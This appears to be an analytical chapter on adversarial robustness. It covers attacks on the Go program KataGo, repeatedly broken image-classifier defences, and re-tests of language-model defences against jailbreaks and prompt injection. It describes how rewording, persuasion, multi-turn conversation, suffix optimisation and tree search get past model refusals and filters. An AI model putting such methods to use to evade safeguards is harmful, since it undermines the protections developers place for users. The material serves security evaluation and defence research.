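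Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, beginning with later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. The original attack no longer worked, but newly trained attacks did. One of them used a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't capture one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the researchers trained another program that beat the May 2024 version by capturing larger rings.

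As their next defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacking program and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With enough search, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each program it had trained against. The final attacking program and another that the researchers had trained separately still beat it often. KataGo also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the version that training had started from.

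For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network, which gradually combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks caused the weakness. The new program played at about the level of top humans when given enough search, but it also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is partly responsible, because a program that plays only itself may never have to learn about rings.

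| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Chosen positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Chosen positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
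| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences did make some attacks harder. The separately trained program in the table won only 4% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. The attack on the vision transformer took more compute than training the transformer, but the transformer had been trained far less than KataGo.

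These results fit the argument that simple attackers should come first because a defender can prepare with little effort for people who repeat a known method. Stopping the original attack took only a few hours of choosing positions and a tiny share of KataGo's training games. But the results also count against fixing known failures before looking for new ones, because KataGo learned to handle only particular kinds of ring, and a human would hardly notice the differences between the kinds.

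People could also use the new variants. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another of the researchers' collections of games, describes how Pelrine studied a ring attack on the December 2023 version and then used it to beat KataGo himself.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore want faster ways to find attacks, so that developers can train on many more examples. They think training on enough examples might make a Go program fully robust, but they have not shown this. If they are right, research on optimised attacks would be part of fixing the simple failure.

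### From Go to other systems

Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system. On average, KataGo plays far better than people, its opponent can make only legal moves, and the rules clearly determine the winner. Tseng and colleagues also point out that Go has no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attacks, although their nine-round defence did weaken KataGo in practice. KataGo's failures show that high average skill does not guarantee robustness, so it is risky to assume that better performance alone will remove simple failures in other domains.

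The Go results are much weaker evidence of how common such hidden failures are. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs they attacked learned mainly by playing against themselves, while an image classifier or a phishing detector learns from examples people have collected. An opponent in Go can also spend a hundred moves or more steering the game towards a rare position, but a phisher may have only one page to get past a detector.

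The attacking program also needed about a million training games against a KataGo that never changed. A company can limit how often people use its system, as Facebook does, and update it while an attacker is still learning, but the attacker may be able to practise on a similar system. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. People who had learned the method from its games did better, and they didn't need access to the internals of the program they were playing.

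## Defences that passed weak tests and failed stronger ones

KataGo's developer stopped the original ring attack within months, but newly trained attacks still won. Similarly, between 2017 and 2020, designers of defences for image classifiers repeatedly reported that a defence had withstood attack, and other researchers then broke it with an attack made for that defence. This history is the best evidence for the worst-case view, because it shows how much a weak test can mislead people who are trying to build secure models.

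### Three rounds of re-testing

By 2017 most attempts to make networks label attacked pictures correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector, they got past all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

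One of the ten defences was a network trained to give attacked digits an extra label. It detected 98.5% of them when the attacks were designed to fool an ordinary network. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to fool the network with the extra label, they succeeded on every digit, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partly, within the limits that the designers had set for the attacker.

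| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| The strongest of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The two defences that survived both trained the network on attacked images. One was Madry's group's version of adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The other's designers claimed much less for it, and their claim held because they had already tested it with a strong attack.

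The weak tests also ranked the defences wrongly. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Under the stronger attack, its accuracy fell to 30%, below that of adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

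| Year of re-test | Defences tested | Defences broken | Defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 10 | almost none |
| 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them partly | about a third |
| 2020 | 13 | 13 | nearly all |

In total, 30 of 32 defences failed. The 32 are not a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas. But they reported on every defence they picked, and the 2018 set included every defence of its type from its conference, so selection can't explain most of the failures.

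The successful attacks of 2020 were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only well-known techniques, but they required thought about each defence. An evaluator has to work out which part of the defence is meant to stop attacks and which attack could defeat it, then try that attack, and start again if the designer changes anything. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Strong tests therefore take a lot of expert time, which is a real drawback of the worst-case view.

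### How a search can fail while the errors remain

Some defences hide the gradient from an attacker without removing the errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten places, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because such a small change has no effect, the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. But 0.71 becomes 1111111000, so an attacker can still alter the network's input with a slightly larger change.

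Athalye and colleagues got around this by computing gradients from a smooth approximation of the encoding, while checking the results on the real model. Their attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 0%, compared with 50% under its designers' attack.

Randomness can hide errors in a similar way. One defence in the table resizes and pads each picture differently every time, so a change that fools the network on one version may fail on the next. Its designers thought that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over only a sample of the choices, and found changes that fooled the network ten times out of ten.

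Seven of the nine defences from 2018 depended on hidden gradients of some kind. In each case, one search method had found few errors in the original test, and the designers concluded that few existed. An attacker can still submit a harmful picture found by any other method, including luck.

### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

Designers can sometimes tell that a search for attacks has failed without inventing a better search. The clearest sign is hardness inversion, in which a defence scores better against the stronger of two attackers.

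Suppose that a model correctly labels 100 unaltered pictures. A black-box attack makes it mislabel 40 of them, and a white-box attack makes it mislabel 25. The model seems to be 60% accurate against the weaker attacker and 75% accurate against the stronger one. But the white-box attacker could submit the 40 altered pictures from the black-box attack, so the model's accuracy against him is at most 60%. If the two attacks succeeded on only 10 of the same pictures, they found

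$$40 + 25 - 10 = 55$$

errors between them, and the accuracy is at most 45%. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to combine attacks picture by picture, counting an error whenever any attack succeeds.

When its designers first tested thermometer encoding, its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images they had computed for a different model. Its true accuracy under attack could not be above 67%, so the white-box test had overestimated its robustness. A later attack reduced accuracy to 30%, so the error was much larger than the designers' results had revealed.

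Other checks can also show that an attack is too weak. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and a larger limit on the changes should never make an attack less successful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by up to 0.5, he can turn every picture the same plain grey. If a model still seems to do better than guessing, the attack must be broken. If random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack has missed, the gradient attack needs improving.

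These checks take little skill, and supporters of either view can use them. But passing them proves little, because a set of equally weak attacks may show no inversion.

### Reasons to measure the worst case

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for measuring worst-case robustness: to protect a system from attackers, to learn whether it could fail by chance, and to compare machines with people.

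Protection from attackers matters only where somebody would gain from an error. Carlini and colleagues concede that this may exclude self-driving cars, one of the field's favourite examples, since few people have a financial motive to harm them. They defend the use of small $l_p$ changes because a model that can't resist them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. That is a good reason to take failures seriously, but a model that resists these small changes may still be insecure.

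Worst-case tests can also help when there is no attacker. If someone trying hard to make a system fail can't do it, chance is unlikely to do it either, provided the tester may make the kinds of change that chance could produce. This is valuable for a system whose rare failures would be disastrous. But a system that seldom fails by chance may still have a severe weakness that an attacker could exploit. Ordinary games, for example, seldom exposed KataGo's severe weakness with rings.

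Comparing the robustness of classifiers with that of people is a way to measure progress in machine learning. Classifiers have come close to human accuracy on some ordinary tests, but small changes that barely affect people can reduce classifiers' accuracy to chance. Carlini and colleagues note, however, that some altered pictures also seem to fool people who see them only briefly.

Evidence about real criminals is relevant only to the security purpose. For all three purposes, an evaluator needs to know how badly the model can fail, and a test that stops the first time a search finds no failure doesn't measure that.

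### Language-model defences in 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that researchers who defended language models repeated many of the earlier mistakes. Many tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general attack algorithm they had not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, so that it works against its user.

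The twelve defences were of four kinds: some add instructions that remind the model of its proper task, some train the model on examples of attacks, some use a second model to filter out suspicious text, and some run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

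The next table covers prompt injections against an AI assistant that uses tools such as email and a calendar. The success rate is the share of test scenarios in which the assistant carried out the attacker's task. The adaptive search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | Kind | Underlying model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% |
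| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |

The MetaSecAlign paper had reported an attack success rate of 2%. The results for jailbreaks were similar. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful answers, failed on every request in the re-test, and a defence that adds an optimised instruction failed on 98%.

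Some defences did lower the search's success rate. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, it fell from 75% of scenarios with no defence to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise these rates, but they did not run one. The filters also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of them with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

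The twelve failures show that tests with fixed attacks could not distinguish a weak defence from a strong one, but not that every defence against prompt injection fails. The re-test left out systems that settle their plan of action before they read any outside text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection can't succeed against such a system because the hidden instructions arrive too late to change the plan, though these systems can do fewer kinds of task.

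### People against a search algorithm

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part. They typed their attacks into a web page, watched what the assistant did and tried again, without being told whether a defence was in place. The competitors beat all 40 challenges.

The competition and the adaptive search had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a defence and a model.

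| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 0% |
| Adaptive search | 69% |
| Best single competitor | 75% |
| All competitors together | 100% |

The last figure somewhat overstates people's advantage over the search, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario while the search had one run. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search. Several runs of the search might have closed the gap.

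Most individual attempts failed. In one challenge with the MELON defence and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% when there was no defence. If each submission had an independent 0.4% chance, then 500 of them would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 87\%.$$

A defence can therefore block nearly every attempt and still fail when many people attack it. The comparison with the undefended model is rough, however. For one filter, the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3% without the defence to 23.8% with it, probably because of differences in who took part and how hard they tried.

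Supporters of the simple-first view can point out that the competitors succeeded by typing and guessing, without using gradients or knowing which defence they faced, so a patient ordinary user might succeed too. But the prizes attracted persistent people, some of them highly skilled, who learned from each failure. A designer who had used only the fixed attack would not have faced such attackers and would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

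The result also shows that the strongest attack need not be an optimised one. In research on image defences, the strongest attacks were algorithms that no person could have matched by hand, but people were often the stronger attackers against language models in 2025. On the worst-case view, a defence should be tested against the strongest available attack, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Nasr and colleagues accordingly advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to make it easy for others to do so.

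### What repeated failure says about the tests

This history can also be used to argue for starting with simple failures. Gilmer and colleagues had complained of "cycles of falsification" when they proposed measuring progress by accuracy on simple transformations kept out of training. The thirteen failures of 2020 strengthened that argument because they came after researchers had improved their methods.

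They also suggested that some of the broken detectors might have been useful against attackers who don't adapt. The detector that recognised 98.5% of attacked digits would stop someone who uses a ready-made attack without changing it. But six of the ten detectors did worse than expected even against an attacker unaware of them. Carlini and colleagues later called resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum, and regretted that the 2017 paper had not made this clear.

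Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer for a given picture. No new attack can overturn such a proof, so it would end the cycle of defences failing against stronger attacks. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the best-known method takes a lot of computation, and its guarantee typically doesn't cover all the changes that are too small for people to notice. Adversarial training offers no proof but has held up in tests. However, it is hard to apply to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Evaluators therefore still have to test most systems by attacking them.

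Worst-case tests can overestimate a model's robustness but not underestimate it, because a better attack only adds to the errors already found. The cycle of proposing and breaking defences wasted the effort of people who built on the broken ones, but it also showed that adversarial training was among the few methods that worked.

A score on held-out transformations stays valid longer because it supports a narrower claim. It can also be a good warning that a defence is weak. Tests with random noise required little effort and cast doubt on JPEG compression and random resizing, but they gave the wrong impression of Madry's digit classifier.

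Random tests also miss errors that an attacker can find, such as one that occurs once in a billion inputs. Holding back whole families of transformations for testing makes the test harder, but the tester still has to think of the families. In the 29 shared scenarios, the fixed attack, which somebody had thought of in advance, never worked, but the competitors thought of other attacks.

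## Chat models and reworded requests

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. Many also add filters that screen the user's messages and the model's answers. A jailbreak gets past these protections. The easiest way to attempt one is to reword the request.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks with its own tests, write this as a formula. Suppose that a model $M$ would refuse a harmful request $P$. The attacker turns $P$ into a new prompt $T(P)$, and a judge decides whether the answer gives him what he originally wanted:

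$$\mathrm{Judge}\big(M(T(P)),\,P\big) = \text{true}.$$

The judge compares the answer with the original request $P$ because the reworded request $T(P)$ may look like a question about something else. $T$ may change the text by any amount, so this attacker belongs to the group that may submit any input, the least restricted of the five in the 2018 proposal.

Attacks on chat models are harder to grade than attacks that slightly alter pictures, because deciding whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous takes judgement. Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the image defences, says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he doesn't know how to write a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise.

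*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) gives two common explanations of why rewording works, both taken from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. One is that a model's training to refuse covers a narrower range of text than its training to understand language, so it may follow a request in an unusual form without recognising it as one to refuse. The other is that developers also train the model to be helpful, and a prompt can set a task where that training outweighs the training to refuse.

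### Suffixes and conversations

In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues applied the optimised attack to chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their algorithm, GCG, uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. Ordinary rewordings worked too. In his talk, Carlini shows the computed suffix alongside requests that people had put inside a story, and he says that all of them got answers.

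Carlini concludes from this that a model looks safe if it refuses the plain request, but its developer needs it to refuse the request however the user words it. He also expects defences for language models to be harder to check than defences for images. He can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human attackers with automated attacks, using 240 harmful requests and four defences built on the small open model Llama 3 8B. Two of the defences, RR (the method behind Circuit Breakers) and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT applies adversarial training to that internal activity. DERTA teaches the model to break off and refuse partway through an answer.

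Up to three people tried each request, one after another, in an ordinary chat window. Each person had 30 minutes and did not see the others' attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if human reviewers and a language model agreed that the answer was harmful. Three of the defences were also tested on the same requests with six automated attacks, including GCG. CYGNET's code is not public, so the results of automated attacks on it come from its designers.

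| Share of 240 requests answered | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in conversation | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| At least one of the automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| GCG alone | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% |

The automated attacks also gave the wrong ranking. They made CYGNET look safer than RR, but people broke it more often.

Li and colleagues stress that the comparison is uneven. The human attackers could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked, while every automated attack had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful conversations on these requests took more than one turn, so part of the difference comes from having more turns rather than human cleverness. The human attackers were also professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Their methods required no gradients or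 access to the model's internals, but an ordinary user would probably have done worse.

Even so, the result is some of the best evidence for the simple-first view. Designers had tested their defences mainly against automated single-message attacks, and three of the four defences stopped nearly all of them. But the defences were still vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, even though users of chat models routinely send more than one.

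### Which failures developers fixed first

The same order shows up in commercial models. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the success rates of three of the attacks, and the average across all 13, for five of the newer models. The first three models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service, while anyone can download the other two.

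| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised search for a prompt | 5% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 95% |
| Rewording inside a harmless-looking task | 79.5% | 68.5% | 27% | 86.5% | 81% |
| Long conversation | 35.5% | 53% | 25% | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| Average of 13 attacks | 23.2% | 16.8% | 23.6% | 61.6% | 61.8% |

On the closed models, the optimised attack almost never worked, but a rewording attack succeeded in up to four out of five attempts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer closed models resist attacks better because their developers train them to reason about the rules before answering, pay outsiders to attack them and add several layers of protection.

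The attacker's access to the model may also explain part of the difference. The optimised attack works best when the attacker can see the model's gradients or the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and a closed service can hide both. An attacker who rewords requests needs to see only the model's answers. The near-zero figures therefore don't prove that the closed models would resist the optimised attack if somebody stole a copy.

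Developers of the leading closed models thus seem to have dealt with the computed attack before the reworded one, the opposite of what the 2018 proposal recommended. The tests don't show whether the developers chose this order or the computed attack was just easier to stop.

### Old disguises and new persuasion

By 2026, many of the well-known rewordings had also stopped working, at least on the strongest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and later added Fable 5.1. Nicola Franco heads the laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence that develops HackAgent, the attack software he used, so he has a reason to want the attacks to succeed. However, he counted a success only when at least four of five judge models, each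 from a different company, rated the answer as harmful. He declares no affiliation with Anthropic.

He used four families of attack. Static obfuscation disguises a request with a fixed rule, such as a code, or puts it into a ready-made role-play. In one-shot persuasion, another language model rewrites the request once, adding a persuasive reason or setting. In iterative refinement, that model revises the request in response to each refusal. Tree search explores several rewrites at once and keeps the most promising.

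| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The table makes static obfuscation look weaker than it is, because Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each as a separate attempt. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 could therefore cover as many as 80 requests, or 1% of the total. Tree search, which counts as one attempt however many prompts it sends, succeeded on 8.5% of requests. The real gap is still large, at least eightfold, but not the fiftyfold difference between the table's percentages.

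Against both Fable models, slightly more than half of tree search's successes came at the first step, before it had much feedback from the model's answers. Often, a newly written prompt, chosen from a few alternatives, was enough to do better than the old disguises.

The rise in persuasion from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 suggests that a simple failure can come back after a developer has nearly removed it. But Franco also changed the language model that wrote the attacks between the two rounds, and persuasion depends entirely on how well that model writes. He argues that a better writer should have helped about equally in every family. He also says that the difference between the two models under tree search disappears when he leaves out prompts that got no answer, but his table still shows a smaller difference, 9.7% against 12.1%. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer writer would settle the matter,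 but he has not done this. He is more certain of the direction of the change than of its size.

His tests also left out some safeguards that real products have, such as output filters and monitoring, which he expects would reduce the success rates. Nobody has checked the judges' decisions by hand on a large scale.

### A change of style

Galisai and colleagues tested how well models keep refusing a request when its style changes but its purpose stays the same. They took requests from a public safety benchmark and had a language model rewrite them in five styles borrowed from literature, theology, bureaucracy and similar sources, with instructions to interpret the text. They sent each version once to 31 models and did not use the answers to improve the prompts. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe.

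The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original requests and to about 55% of the rewritten ones, with rates ranging from 37% to 65% depending on the style of rewriting. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate of any provider's, at 16.7%, followed by MiniMax's at 29%. OpenAI's and Qwen's were at around 42%, and several other providers' were above 65%. Some of the researchers had introduced two earlier attacks of this kind, so they too had an interest in showing that such attacks work widely.

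Galisai and colleagues' figure of 16.7% for Anthropic's models looks hard to reconcile with Franco's figures of 0.17% and 0.04% for static obfuscation, because in both cases the attacker prepares the prompt in advance and never adjusts it. Some of the difference must come from how the tests were run. Galisai and colleagues published in April 2026, so they probably used older models than Franco did, and they required only two of three judges to agree.

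Another likely reason is that Franco's disguises were more familiar. They came from a collection that researchers had published in 2024, which gave developers time to train against them, while the literary styles were much newer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made a similar assumption in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of seven closed models by the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected jailbreak techniques from papers, code and online forums but usually wrote their own versions, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely. In their experience, a technique's underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt.

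This makes it difficult to say when simple failures have been fixed. A ready-made role-play from 2024 and a literary rewriting from 2026 are both simple attacks, but the role-play now fails against the best models, while the rewriting sometimes succeeds. Simple attacks take about as much skill as before, but the prompts that work have changed and will change again when developers train on the new styles. A score on "simple attacks" therefore partly measures how long those attacks have been public.

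The distinction between simple failures and sophisticated attacks is also blurring because sophisticated attacks are becoming easier to run. Tree search is an optimised attack, but Franco's version used an open-source toolkit and an openly available language model, and no expert guided it. People can use it without understanding how it works, as with the deepfake app in the Chinese tax case.

If "simple failures first" means that work on optimised attacks should wait until no reworded request gets past a model, that work might never start. The milder demand that developers at least block attacks that are already public is much easier to defend. Timm and colleagues base their standard on it, saying that a model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protection that its competitors already use.

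### Whether fixing rewordings stops a search

Supporters of the simple-first view would expect a model that resists rewording to also be harder for an algorithm to break. Franco's figures allow a rough check. Fable 5 often returned nothing, answering only 56% of the persuasion and tree-search prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8, so the next table counts only the prompts that got some answer.

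| Share of answered prompts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Persuasion worked less than a quarter as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but tree search worked almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 answered at all, its resistance to a single persuasive message gave little protection against an attacker who could try several.

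This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the three models did not answer the same prompts, and those that Fable 5 answered may have been unusually hard to recognise as harmful. An empty response also gives an attacker nothing, whatever the reason for it, so the unadjusted drop under tree search from 8.5% to 5.0% is a real gain in safety. It may make the model less useful to honest users, which Franco did not measure. Li and colleagues report similar complaints from their attackers, one of whom found all the defended models "TOO safe" to be pleasant to use.

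Stronger safeguards seem to have made attackers work harder. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that attackers have had to turn to more complex jailbreaks, but that automated search still gets past the company's filters.

Crude tests can still help find where a skilled attacker would succeed. Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and asked one experienced tester to assemble another 500 from the same techniques. They compared average success rates on Grok and Gemini models in five areas, such as biological weapons and hacking. The random attacks did well in nearly the same areas as the tester's attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The tester mostly exploited known weaknesses more effectively instead of finding new ones.

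However, both sets were static and built from the same components. The correlation is therefore not evidence about attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which Timm and colleagues left for later because of the resources they require.

### Strong models and weak ones

Closed models now differ from each other about as strikingly as they differ from open ones. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of the five areas. They tested in June and July 2026.

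| Universal jailbreaks found | Among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros fit Franco's finding that static attacks rarely work on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but some attempts may still have succeeded, because an attack that works on half of the requests isn't universal. If none of 1,000 random combinations of techniques is universal, the true share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because $0.997^{1000} \approx 5\%$. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so there could still be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

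As with the Fable models, a newer version was not always safer. The tester found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

The advice to begin with simple failures is easy to accept for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random combinations of known techniques already break both models, and other companies have published defences that work better, so their developers have little immediate need for research into stronger attacks. Tests with public static techniques no longer reveal many failures in GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, so their developers need stronger attacks to find the remaining ones.

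Open models pose a further problem because attackers can download and alter them without having to get past a company's filters. Researchers have built safeguards meant to survive even retraining on harmful material. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two simple, well-known methods that involve no retraining or gradient-based optimisation. On three collections of harmful requests, attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The designers had prepared for the more demanding attack, but nobody had systematically tested these safeguards against the easier ones.

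## How the difficulty of an attack is measured

The safeguards meant to survive retraining failed against attacks that most people would call easier. But an attack can be easy in several ways, and ranking attacks by a different measure can reverse their order.

Apruzzese and colleagues analyse a 2021 contest in which entrants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same on screen but got past seven machine-learning detectors. Entrants couldn't see inside the detectors, but every query returned the probability that a page was phishing, and a page got past a detector if that probability was below 0.1. Teams with the same number of successes were ranked by how few queries they had made. A public leaderboard showed scores and query counts during the 42-day contest.

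Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | People | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 2 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | not reported | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 1 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | not reported | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners made 47% fewer queries than the entrant in third place. If the contest had counted working time instead, he or she would probably have beaten them easily. Two people over 42 days is 84 person-days, seven times the 12 person-days of one person over 12 days. (Apruzzese and colleagues call it an eightfold difference, which doesn't match their own figures.)

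A ratio of seven overstates the difference in effort, because the winners deliberately waited to see how many queries their rivals needed. Counting from each team's first submission, the winners took 22 person-days and the third-placed entrant took 7, a ratio of about three. That count leaves out any work they did before first submitting. The organisers logged submissions, not individual queries, so nobody knows how many hours either team worked.

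The scoring rule also changed how people attacked. The winners said they first planned to train a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw a leader with only 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because the leader reached 343 on day 41 and the winners submitted nine pages that beat every detector only seven hours later. They still think that without a public leaderboard the winners might have copied the detectors, which would probably have taken less human work. The fourth team used the most queries in the table, 9,982, but these seem to have come from a script, so its attack may have been one of the least laborious.

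The better method for a real phisher depends on whether the company he is attacking blocks anyone who makes a thousand queries. If it does, the script is useless and he needs somebody who knows web pages as well as the winners did. Otherwise, he can let the script run overnight.

### What each measure leaves out

Researchers commonly use six measures of difficulty, and each tends to make one side of the dispute look stronger.

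| Measure | What it captures | What it hides | View it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation | How far the input moves from the original | How hard the change is to find | Worst-case |
| Queries | Exposure to limits and bans | Human time, and practice on a copy | Simple-first |
| Success after a number of tries | The effect of persistence | What each try costs | Worst-case |
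| Computing cost | The price of running a search | The work of designing it | Worst-case |
| Knowledge assumed | What the attacker must find out first | Skill | Simple-first |
| Hours of expert work | The time and skill needed to find an attack | How cheaply others can reuse it | Simple-first |

Small perturbations are often the hardest to make. A phisher can blur a logo in seconds, which is a large change by any $l_p$ norm, but needs an algorithm to make a change too small to see. Ranking attacks by how small the perturbation is therefore puts computed changes at the top and leaves the easiest attacks out of the comparison.

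Success rates mean little without the number of tries. An attack that rarely works on the first try may succeed on most targets within 50 tries, and a researcher could honestly report either rate. The higher rate suits a worst-case assessment, but it is only relevant to attackers who can keep trying after dozens of failures. A spammer with one good account can't risk that many.

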